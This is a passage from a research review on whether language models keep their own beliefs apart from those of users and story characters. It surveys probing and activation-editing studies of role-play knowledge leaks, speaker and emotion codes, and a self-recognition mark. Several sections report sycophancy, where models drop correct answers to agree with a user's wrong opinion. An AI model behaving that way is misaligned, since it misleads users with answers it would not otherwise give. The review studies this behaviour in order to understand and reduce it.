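What is true in a story can also differ from what a reader believes about the world. A reader can accept that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing he existed. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, look for representations that better deserve to be called a model's beliefs. They test whether a probe's direction tracks the truth, whether editing it changes behaviour, whether the resulting judgements are consistent, and whether the same direction works across subjects. Large models did well on the first two tests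 and moderately on consistency, and probes trained on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Such a direction is a better candidate for the model's own view than the oracle probe's, and it would be useful to check whether the two directions coincide when a story contradicts the model's knowledge.

### A model that knows less than Noor

A better experiment would give the model less information than someone else has. Suppose that the coworker empties the pitcher and refills it from one of two cartons, oat or almond, while Noor watches. The story doesn't reveal which carton he used. The researcher makes the model guess what is in the pitcher, and only then tosses a coin to settle which milk it was. If the model guesses almond, the possibilities are:

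| Story | In the pitcher | Noor believes | The model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Noor sees the swap | Almond | Almond | Almond |
| Original, Noor misses the swap | Almond | Oat | Almond |
| New, the coin gives oat | Oat | Oat | Almond (a guess) |
| New, the coin gives almond | Almond | Almond | Almond (a guess) |

The answer of a model that has understood the text always matches the truth in the original stories, but only half the time in the new ones.

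A probe can't read the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened, but one trained on the original oracle labels might predict the model's guess. If the probe detects only what a story states, it should fail to predict the guess, because the new story doesn't state which milk is in the pitcher. If it tracks what the model takes to be true, its output should tend to match the guess.

Hints in the text could influence the guess and the probe in the same way, for example if the model favours whichever milk the story mentions last. The researcher should therefore vary the order in which the story mentions them, and look for stories on which two models guess differently. If each model's probe still matched that model's guess, a hint in the text could not by itself explain the match, because both models read the same words.

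The experiment could also test whether the model represents Noor's position separately. The model should answer that Noor knows what is in the pitcher, even though the model itself has to guess. An edit that changes its guess from almond to oat should not change that answer. The researcher could bring in a user by replacing Noor with one who reports having watched the coworker but doesn't mention which carton he used.

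### Characters who know too much

Role-play is a behavioural test of whether models keep two states of knowledge apart, this time with the model knowing more than the character. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in game scenes. In one scene, two mechanics talk about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, but they are speaking Spanish, which the character listening to them doesn't know. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said.

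Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often a reply used the hidden fact from its own scene and subtracted how often it used the one from the twin, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. A score of 0 means that the character's replies give away nothing about the hidden fact, and 100 means that every reply reveals it.

Eleven models with publicly available weights scored 67 on average for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Yet when asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, the score was still 68. In one reply, the character denies understanding the speech and then names its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about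 the parking lot, though."

So a model can identify what a character knows and still fail to use that information when it speaks as the character. In Noor's story, a model that correctly answers "What does Noor believe?" might still mention almond milk when speaking as Noor.

The leading proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 or less in every condition of the main test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 5.4. These models used almost all the information that a character was allowed to have, so their low scores didn't come from refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the scene listed only the character's languages, but 3 when it reasoned for longer.

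The separation can depend on details unrelated to who knows what. Gemma-4-31B scored 0 for unheard speech in one format and 62 when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data. On a new set of scenes, the same change raised its score from 0 to 96. When Zhang changed several features together, the scores of two of the proprietary models also rose, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. A probe or an activation edit tested in only one format could miss this kind of failure.

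Zhang didn't examine activations, so the leaks could have more than one cause. The model may stop representing the limits of the character's knowledge while it writes, or it may represent them throughout but continue the scene as an all-knowing author would. Asking the models to write the character's line as the scene's author produced almost as many leaks as role-play, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The leaks stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character could perceive, but a model that never receives the hidden fact doesn't have to separate its own knowledge from the character's.

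## The user's stated belief against the model's own answer

Unlike Noor, a user talks to the model directly and often states a belief outright, as the user with the flu did. The user's belief is easy to confuse with the model's own, because the words that mark a participant's own viewpoint in a brain-imaging experiment can mark the user's viewpoint in a chat.

### Whom "I" names

In the story experiment, the researchers addressed the stories to the participant, so "you" was the person in the scanner. In a chat, the user writes to the model, so the "I" in "I believe the right answer is B" is the user, and for the model this is somebody else's view. Sycophancy researchers still call this a first-person prompt and compare it with third-person prompts such as "They believe the right answer is B".

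| The user's message | Who holds the belief | Viewpoint, for the model |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe the right answer is B" | The user | Other's |
| "They believe the right answer is B" | A third party | Other's |
| The question alone, or "What do you think?" | The model | Own |

Suppose a researcher reuses the first-person and third-person labels from human studies and subtracts activations for third-person prompts from activations for first-person prompts. Both kinds of prompt contain the belief of someone other than the model, and the model's own answer to the question is common to both, so the subtraction tends to remove that answer. This leaves the difference between the user and a third party. A model may well represent that difference, but it isn't evidence about the model's own viewpoint.

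### "I believe" and "they believe"

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When the user's message opened with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since a model guessing among four options would pick the user's answer 25% of the time.

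To compare "I" with "they", the researchers added a line about the believer's expertise in either the first or the third person. All seven models agreed with the belief more often when the line was in the first person. The reported average gap is 13.6 percentage points, though the detailed results in the paper's appendix average about 16.

Wang and colleagues conclude that expertise doesn't affect models' agreement because the models don't encode it. That explanation fits the "I" prompts, where agreement averaged 63% with beginners and 62% with experts, but not the "they" prompts. There, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 24% of the wrong answers attributed to beginners and 35% of those attributed to experts, and Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar difference. A beginner's opinion seems to influence these models less than an expert's when the beginner is a third party, but not when the beginner is the user.

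The researchers then used the logit lens to look for the layers where the opinion takes effect. This method puts an intermediate layer's activations through the model's final step, as if the model had to answer there. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither answer was ahead in the early layers. When the prompt had no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead in layers 16 to 19. When it included the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the correct answer never became a strong favourite. The "I" and "they" prompts had similar effects until about layer 24, after which "I" moved the model's predictions further from those it made without an opinion.

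This looks like overwriting, in which the user's claim stops the model's own answer from forming. But the logit lens only detects information already expressed as a preference for the next word. A model could carry its own answer in another form, which the lens would miss but a trained probe might find. Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with and without the opinion, and agreement rose or fell as expected. In Llama, however, they made the swap at the last layer, where the activations already contain the finished answer.

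### The user's opinion as evidence

An opinion from the user gives the model two things at once: a claim about the answer, and the fact that the claim is the user's. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated them. They asked models for probabilities, for example that a negotiation would end in a certain way, with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party, or with "I believe". The extra effect of the user is the change in log-odds between the last two:

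$$\text{user effect} = \log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{third party}}}{1-p_{\text{third party}}}$$

The effect was positive in all six models for which the paper reports it, from 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 in the smallest Llama model. If the model's estimate was 50% when a third party held the opinion, those effects would raise it to about 52% and 76%. In GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total shift appeared when anyone held the opinion, even if it wasn't the user. Atwell and colleagues treat these probabilities as behaviour and make no claim about internal states.

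More recent models also treat a user's belief largely as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic by attributing the same false claims to different sources. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. It also made little difference whether the reply would be seen by the user or only by a private grader, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user.

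In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights (the fixed numbers a model learns in training), choosing those that contributed most to agreement with users. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used new examples of users' opinions. Agreeing with users and accepting claims from credible sources therefore rely on partly shared mechanisms.

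A researcher who compares activations with and without a user's opinion may therefore find a signature that mostly indicates that the prompt contains a claim about the answer. A textbook quotation in place of the user's opinion could produce much of the same signature.

### When the user is always wrong

Wang and colleagues' experiment always gave the user a false opinion, which is reasonable for measuring sycophancy but bad for training a probe to detect what the user believes.

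Suppose a researcher uses only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, and pairs each with a user who believes a wrong answer. For each question, the probe receives activations for two statements, the correct answer and the user's answer. The user's answer is always false, so a probe that detects falsehood will identify the user's belief every time. The same probe with its output reversed will identify the model's own answer, which is always true. The researcher would then report two accurate probes, one for each viewpoint, even though the model might represent only whether a statement is true.

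*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares a model's agreement with users who are right and with users who are wrong, and finds that the two correspond to different directions in the activations. This may be because the model represents its own answer even while it agrees with a mistaken user, or simply because one user's statement is true and the other's is false. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it includes only questions the model can answer correctly, where the model's own answer always matches the truth.

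### Two labels for the same activations

To avoid the trap, a researcher has to make the model's answer, the user's opinion and the truth vary independently. Take short medical claims such as "Antibiotics cure flu". The researcher first asks the model about each claim several times, in fresh conversations with no opinion, and keeps those on which its answer is stable. From these the researcher picks 400:

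| | Model says true | Model says false |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 100 | 100 |
| Claim is false | 100 | 100 |

A coin toss then decides whether the user believes or rejects each claim. The user states this opinion in a new conversation, and the researcher records the activations at the last token before the model's reply. The recording has to come after the opinion because attention heads carry information only forward. If the question comes before the opinion, the activations at the question are the same whatever the user says next. A probe on those activations could find the model's own answer, but it couldn't show whether the model still represents that answer after reading the opinion.

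The researcher fits separate linear probes for the model's earlier answer and the user's opinion on the same activations, plus two more as checks, and tests them all on new claims. With invented scores, the clearest possible outcomes are:

| What the activations carry | Own answer | User's opinion | Truth | Whether model and user agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both views (separation) | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
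| Only the user's view (overwriting) | 50% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the truth (truth-tracking) | 50% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Only whether the two agree | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |

In the first row, the activations contain enough information to work out whether the user's belief and the model's answer agree, but a linear probe can't detect this. Agreement depends on the combination of the two views, which a weighted sum can't express.

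Real results would be messier, but balancing the claims still matters. If the model were right about 90% of the claims and the researcher used them all, a probe that tracked only the truth would predict the model's own answer 90% of the time.

The most informative conversations are those in which the model abandons its earlier answer and repeats the user's opinion. If the own-answer probe, trained on all the conversations, can still recover the earlier answer in these, the activations still contain it. A new probe trained only on these conversations wouldn't be good evidence of this. When there are only two possible answers, the earlier answer is always the opposite of the user's opinion, so the probe could detect the opinion and reverse it.

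A high score for the user's opinion is weaker evidence, because the opinion is written in the prompt. Some test prompts should therefore have the user mention a view they reject, as in "My brother says antibiotics cure flu, but I think he's wrong". A probe that only detects which claim the message contains will fail on these prompts.

The overwriting pattern would also be ambiguous, for the reason Shapira and colleagues give. If a model has changed its answer because it took the user's opinion as evidence, the earlier answer is no longer its own view. To check for this, the researcher could add conversations in which the user admits to choosing the opinion by coin toss. A coin toss provides no evidence about the right answer, so a model that still adopts the opinion has not been reasonably persuaded.

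### What the sycophancy probes detect

None of the 2026 probing studies of sycophancy uses this design. Most of their probes detect whether the model gave in to the user, and such a probe can be very accurate without any information about what the model would have answered on its own.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied two models with three to four billion parameters. After the model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model either keeps its answer or drops it. Probes distinguished the two outcomes with up to 99.6% accuracy. But the two conversations printed in the paper are identical until the model's second reply, so a probe can distinguish them only by responding to that reply, which in one case starts with an apology. The user also doesn't propose an alternative,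 so the model has no competing answer to represent.

Steering along the probes' directions in selected attention heads lowered the share of correct answers that the models abandoned, from 52% to 25% in Llama-3.2 and from 41% to 34% in Gemma-3. Genadi and colleagues also compared these directions with ones that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was −0.22, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Steering Gemma-3 towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but didn't make it abandon correct ones less often. Giving in to a user therefore seems to involve more than a shift towards falsehood.

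Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether probes transfer between factual claims, where the user is wrong, and opinions, where there is no right answer. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual conversations reached an AUC of 0.91 on opinions, so it can't have been detecting only falsehood, because the opinions weren't false. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same test gave 0.61, not far above chance. In both models, Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, so the label describes what the model has just done. In the opinion conversations, the model started out neutral and had no answer of its own to keep.

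Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, used better-matched prompts. Each question appears in four forms, with or without the user's belief, and with a supplied answer that either agrees with that belief or opposes it. The researchers held the supplied answer fixed and subtracted the activations without the belief from those with it. To measure the effect on behaviour, they left the answer open and computed what they call the belief push:

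$$\Delta = s(\text{with belief}) - s(\text{without belief})$$

Here *s* is the model's preference for the answer that agrees with the user over the one that doesn't, and the push is how much *s* rises when the prompt includes the user's belief. If *s* is −2 without the belief and +1 with it, the push is 3. In three models, the push was negligible in early layers and rose sharply in the middle and late ones. Swapping activations between matched prompts identified the parts of the model that caused the push.

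The direction that Hassani and colleagues found indicates that the user has stated a belief, but not which answer the user believes, because their design balances the answers. Editing the activations only to the extent that they contained this signal removed up to 90% of the belief's effect. This brought the models close to their usual preferences, so they probably still had the information needed to work out their own answers. It does not show that they already represented their own answer alongside the user's.

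### Answers that outlast the user's opinion

Models that reason in writing before they answer let researchers watch the change as it happens. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) first checked that four such models could answer science questions without pressure, then had a user suggest a wrong answer after a short personal conversation. After each sentence of reasoning, he compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answer and the user's answer.

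In one case, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. When the model had read this but not yet begun reasoning, it gave the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, about 220 times the probability of the user's. After it wrote a sentence about the village, the user's answer was about 11 times as probable as the correct one. Duszenko found that, across the four models, agreement with the user built up gradually during the reasoning and wasn't settled by the prompt.

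Sometimes the correct answer lasts even longer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's reasoning withstood pressure but its final answer did not. In 84% of these cases, the correct option was still the most probable next token right after the reasoning. However, both studies measure a single preference between competing answers, which can shift from one answer to the other without the model representing two people's beliefs.

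The best evidence that a model's own view persists comes from questions with no correct answer, where a probe can't rely on the truth. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it for help, once as a user who leaned one way and once as a user who leaned the other, so the user's opinion was independent of the model's.

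On public policy, a model called Ministral 14B mostly argued for whatever the user thought, and its replies barely reflected the side it had chosen for itself. A linear probe on its activations still recovered that side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

But Pradhan and colleagues trained the probe to detect whether the model's side matched the view in the prompt. Researchers can infer the model's side from the probe only because they already know that view. This result corresponds to the last row of the table of outcomes, and a model could produce it without representing the two views separately. The same direction also worked when the user asked for the best argument for a view without claiming to hold it. The probe may therefore measure how the model rates the view in the prompt, whether or not anyone believes it.

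Pushing the activations against the model's own side reversed the advice of two of the three models that could be edited, while an equally strong push in a random direction did not. Qwen3.8-27B's advice went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it, on a scale from −4 to 4. The same push had almost no effect when the task was to argue for an assigned view. However, removing the pushed direction from the activations did not affect the advice, and the full push was three times the natural difference between agreeing and disagreeing. The models may carry the same information elsewhere, or the push may have been strong enough to cause something that doesn't normally happen.

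The researchers scored only which side the edited models' replies favoured. They didn't ask the models what the user believed, so the results don't show whether the edit changed only the model's own position or also its representation of the user's.

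## Keeping track of two speakers in a conversation

A model must store its own position separately from the user's for an edit to change the first without changing the second. In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a model stores facts about several people's personality traits, rather than their beliefs, at once. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may depend on the same ability, since a model may have to represent both what is true and what the user believes.

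### A probe with several slots

In the main experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight people, one after another. Each description conveyed one of 15 traits through behaviour, such as waking at dawn without an alarm. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the four full stops in each description, 32 tokens in total.

An ordinary linear probe gives one answer per token. That is a problem if the last full stop in Bob's description carries both Bob's trait and the trait of Alice, who came just before him. A multi-slot probe has several sets of weights, or slots, and learns which to use for which person. In simplified form, it computes

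$$p_{t,e} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{t,e,k}\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_t)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* stands for the activations at token *t*, and *p<sub>t,e</sub>* gives the predicted probability of each of the 15 traits for person *e*. Each slot *k* works like a linear probe with its own weights *W<sub>k</sub>*, except that it scores every trait at once, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The probe averages the slots' predictions using the routing weights *r*, which sum to 1. To find Alice's trait in Bob's description, for example, the probe might give one slot a weight of 0.9 and the others a combined 0.1.

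Training sets the probe's routing along with its other weights, without specifying what each slot is for. The researchers can then check which slots the probe uses for whom. The table shows the probe's percentage accuracy with different numbers of slots. The last row covers conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing people.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
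|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, conversation | 29.2 | 46.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

The probe has to identify the trait of everyone mentioned so far, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairings of a description with a person. Eight of these involve the current person and seven the previous one. By a rough calculation, a probe that always identified the current person's trait and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also always identified the previous person's trait would score about 46%. The scores with one and two slots are close to these figures.

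The way the traits were divided among slots fits this interpretation. One slot held the current person's trait and another held the previous person's. The two slots' directions were largely orthogonal (at right angles), so a change along one barely affects what the probe reads from the other. A third slot mostly held the trait of the first person in the list. Separate probes for every combination of token and person gave similar results, so the pattern isn't an artefact of the multi-slot design.

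### What the model does with the previous person's trait

The researchers then edited activations to find out which questions depend on the code for the previous person. One question was "Who came after Alice?", and the correct answer was Bob. In a second list, Alice and Carol had swapped places, so David came after Alice. The researchers copied the activations for Bob and David from this list into the first, which shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. The model therefore seems to answer by searching for the person whose activations mark Alice as the previous person.

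The model also used this code to compare neighbouring people in a list. When it was asked whether any two neighbours had opposite traits, editing the activations at "Bob is cool" to indicate that the previous person was uncool made it more likely to answer yes.

The model didn't use the code to answer "Is anyone tall?" When Alice was tall, a probe could detect this from Bob's activations. But copying Bob's activations from a list where Alice was tall into one where she wasn't had almost no effect on the answer, whereas copying Alice's own activations did affect it. The same was true when the model had to name the tall person.

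In the flu chat, this dependence on the question could mislead a researcher. If they changed a copy of the user's belief at a later token and then asked the model what the user thinks, they might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that copy. The model might still use it to notice that the user disagrees.

Storing two facts of the same kind at one token seems to be harder. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", a model has to link the word "food" to both people in different ways. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on questions about such sentences, although most models had almost no trouble when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable on the combined sentences, so stronger models may store such facts differently from the models whose activations the researchers examined.

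### Same speaker or other speaker

The conversation experiment comes closer to testing whether a model separates its own viewpoint from the user's. The user and the assistant took turns describing people, one per message. The researchers gave the probe five slots, and none turned out to belong permanently to the user or the assistant. Two again held the current and the previous person. Another held earlier people described by the current speaker, so it held the assistant's people during an assistant message and the user's during a user message. A further slot seemed to combine the first person mentioned with earlier people described by the other speaker.

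Here is how an idealised code of this kind would work in a conversation of four messages:

| Message | Whose message | Code during message 3 | Code during message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maya is patient | User | Same speaker | Other speaker |
| 2. Tom is blunt | Assistant | Other speaker | Same speaker |
| 3. Ines is shy | User | Current person | Other speaker |
| 4. Omar is brave | Assistant | Not yet mentioned | Current person |

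Maya's code changes between messages 3 and 4 only because the current speaker changes. If the chat template assigned every message to the opposite party, the second column would change but the last two would not. The code therefore distinguishes Maya from Tom, but you can't tell from the code alone which party is the model.

A chess program could label each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. These labels would keep the two sides separate, but they wouldn't show which side the program was playing.

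To work that out, the model also needs the current speaker's identity, which the chat template supplies. The model normally writes only the assistant's messages, so "same speaker" always means the assistant while it is writing. A relative code may therefore be enough to keep the two parties separate.

A relative code can look like a fixed one in assistant messages, because the assistant is always the current speaker there. Testing on user messages can distinguish the two. If a probe is trained on assistant messages to detect which people the assistant described, and the model has a fixed assistant code, the probe should also work on user messages. If the code is relative, the probe will instead pick out the people the user described, and score well below 50%.

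The evidence is weaker for a speaker code than for the codes for the current and previous person. When speakers strictly alternate, anyone the current speaker described earlier is always two, four or six people back, so the slot might respond to distance rather than to the speaker. Messages that each describe several people would help separate these explanations, but the clean slot structure broke down in such messages. The additional slots also differed between the Qwen and Llama models, and the small Qwen3-0.6B had only the slots for the current and previous person.

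Traits from the user's messages remained slightly easier to decode later in the conversation than traits from the assistant's. The researchers suggest that training may teach a model to rely more on the user's previous message than on its own.

### When a speaker describes themselves

The researchers also rewrote one assistant message and one user message as self-descriptions, changing "they wake at dawn" to "I wake at dawn". The probe found these traits in the same slots as before, with about the same accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B did not treat self-descriptions differently either.

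This is evidence against a separate store for facts about oneself, but it does not rule out other kinds of self-representation. The researchers wrote the assistant's self-description as part of a game, so the model probably did not represent waking at dawn as a fact about itself. A probe for traits could also miss a mark that was the same for every trait. If the model shifted all activations in its own messages by the same amount, the probe might still rank the traits in the same order. A self-index is a mark of this general kind, and Li and colleagues later found one in 13 of 25 models.

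### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar relative code for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each party a random emotion, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they averaged activations to obtain four vectors:

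| | During the human's messages | During the assistant's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Current speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Current speaker |

The two "current speaker" vectors resembled each other, as did the two "other speaker" vectors, and the two pairs were nearly orthogonal. If the model had one code for the human's emotions and another for the assistant's, the two vectors in each row would have been similar. The pattern was the same when Sofroniew and colleagues renamed the parties "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it doesn't depend on one of them being the assistant.

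As with the traits, a simpler explanation is that the vectors may partly distinguish emotion in the current message from emotion in the previous one. The current speaker's emotion shows in the message the model is processing, while the other speaker's shows in earlier messages.

Activation edits suggest that the "other speaker" vectors have a social meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues added them to Claude's activations while it replied to the greeting "Hi, Claude." The vector for an angry current speaker made Claude's reply sound aggressive, whereas the vector for an angry other speaker made it apologise to a user who had shown no anger. The vector for a frightened other speaker made Claude offer reassurance. Not every edit worked this well, as the vector for a surprised other speaker made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

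These vectors also seem to include the current speaker's likely reaction. The vector for an angry other speaker was most similar to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. Editing Claude's representation of the user's mood could therefore also change Claude's own response directly, which makes it harder to show that Claude represents the user's mood separately from its own reaction. Some of the overlap may come from the dialogues, which Claude wrote, perhaps more convincingly when the two speakers' emotions naturally went together.

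The emotion codes depend on both the speaker and the moment. In eight test prompts, the emotions Claude represented at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those it represented just before its reply (r = 0.11). The emotions just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional tone (r = 0.87). Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The probe did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They found no good evidence that Claude keeps a constantly active record of each speaker's mood, though it might still draw on earlier messages when the mood becomes relevant.

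Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the lack of a privileged first-person view comes from training, in which a model first learns to predict text by all kinds of people and only later learns to play the assistant. They add that Claude may have assistant-specific representations that their method missed. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a similar arrangement of emotions in Gemma-2-27B but excluded the analyses involving an assistant.

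Another model, the small Gemma-3-4B-IT, shows some evidence of assistant-specific representations. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied it with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Amplifying certain features made role-played characters behave like the assistant, for example by admitting to being an AI. In the middle and later layers they examined, these features were active when the model answered as the assistant, less active when it played a character, and inactive when it wrote a story. The features may mark the assistant's manner of speaking but not which facts or opinions are its own.

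## The same text as the model's message or as the user's

In the conversation experiments, the user and the assistant described different people or expressed different emotions, so their messages differed in content as well as in speaker. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a test in which they put the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that, at least in principle, only its conversational role changes. They ran the test on 25 models with publicly available weights.

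### One text in three messages

The 150 texts are neutral descriptions. One, for example, lists the entries on a ledger page and states that the back is blank. None contains "I" or "you", names a role or gives an instruction, so the wording doesn't indicate who is speaking.

For each text, Li and colleagues compared the activations of the three versions at every layer. Write *D<sub>AU</sub>* for the distance between the assistant and user versions, *D<sub>AS</sub>* for the distance between the assistant and system versions, and *D<sub>US</sub>* for the distance between the user and system versions. The distance ratio for the assistant version is

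$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each of them. Then *R<sub>A</sub>* is 2/8 = 0.25. For the user version, the ratio is 8 divided by the average of 8 and 2, which is 1.6, and the system version has the same ratio. The version with the smallest ratio is the farthest from the other two. If all three distances were equal, every ratio would be 1. This invented example is close to a real case, since *R<sub>A</sub>* was 0.26 after the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B.

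A layer marks the model's own messages if *R<sub>A</sub>* is the smallest ratio for at least 80% of the 75 texts kept for testing. Li and colleagues applied this criterion to the text itself and to the last token before the reply. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth meets it in either place. Thirteen of the 25 models have a self-index, and in Qwen3.8-27B all 64 layers meet the criterion.

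This criterion measures how consistently the assistant version differs from the other two, not by how much. Distances of 7, 8 and 8 would also make *R<sub>A</sub>* the smallest ratio (0.88 against 1.07), and activations contain no measurement noise that could hide such a small difference. One of the three versions will nearly always be farthest from the other two, and sometimes that will be the assistant version by chance. The geometry is therefore only initial evidence for the mark, and the case for it depends on how the models use it.

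### Recognising a message as one's own

Li and colleagues asked each model whether "you (the AI assistant)", the user or the system had written the message before the question. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for them than for either user or system messages.

Seven models passed the test. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. When it could reason first, it answered "you" for 96% of its own messages and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, but it answered "you" for only 17% of its own messages and up to 5% of the others, so it was wrong about most of its own messages.

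All seven have the mark. Another six have the mark but don't recognise their messages, and the remaining 12 have neither. If recognition had nothing to do with the mark, the seven models would be like a random draw from the 25. The chance that the first one drawn has the mark is 13/25, the chance for the second is then 12/24, and so on:

$$\frac{13}{25} \times \frac{12}{24} \times \frac{11}{23} \times \frac{10}{22} \times \frac{9}{21} \times \frac{8}{20} \times \frac{7}{19} = \frac{1716}{480700} \approx 0.004$$

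The final fraction is the number of ways to choose seven models from the 13 with the mark, divided by the number of ways to choose seven from all 25.

The calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two are Qwen3.8 models. Related models are likely to behave alike, so the evidence is weaker than 0.004 suggests. The probability also depends on the cut-offs. When Li and colleagues required only 70% of the texts instead of 80%, three more models gained the mark and the probability rose to 0.024.

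One model, Moonlight-16B-A3B, was nearly an exception to the pattern. It has no mark under the main criterion, but it gave "you" a probability of 66% for its own messages and 59% for the others, and the probability was higher for its own messages in 136 of the 150 texts. If the margin required for recognition had been slightly lower, it could have counted as a model that recognises its messages without having the mark.

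The mark is also associated with a difference in how models read. Li and colleagues compared each model's next-token predictions on the same text when it was presented as the assistant's, the user's or the system's message. In the seven models that recognise their own messages, switching the text from the user or the system to the assistant typically changed the predictions 5.1 times as much as switching it between the user and the system. The figure was 1.3 for models that have the mark but don't recognise their own messages, and 0.46 for models with neither.

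In the seven models, changing one word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", typically had 8% as much effect as moving the text from the user's message to the assistant's. In the models with neither the mark nor recognition, it had 81% as much effect.

### Copying the mark to another message

To find out whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. To remove the mark from an assistant message, they replaced its activations' values along those directions with the values from the user version. To add the mark to a user message, they did the reverse. They left the rest of the activations unchanged.

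The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edits and how much of the gap between the two kinds of message each edit closed. The random edits replaced values along eight random directions.

| Model | "You", own message | "You", user's message | Removal | Random removal | Installation | Random installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 2% | 65% | 1% |
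| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 71% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | −6% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | −1% | 52% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 36% | 126% | −4% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 21% | 103% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | −2% | 9% | 0% |

In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, for example, installation closed 65% of a 76-percentage-point gap, so the model claimed a user's message about 53% of the time, up from 4%.

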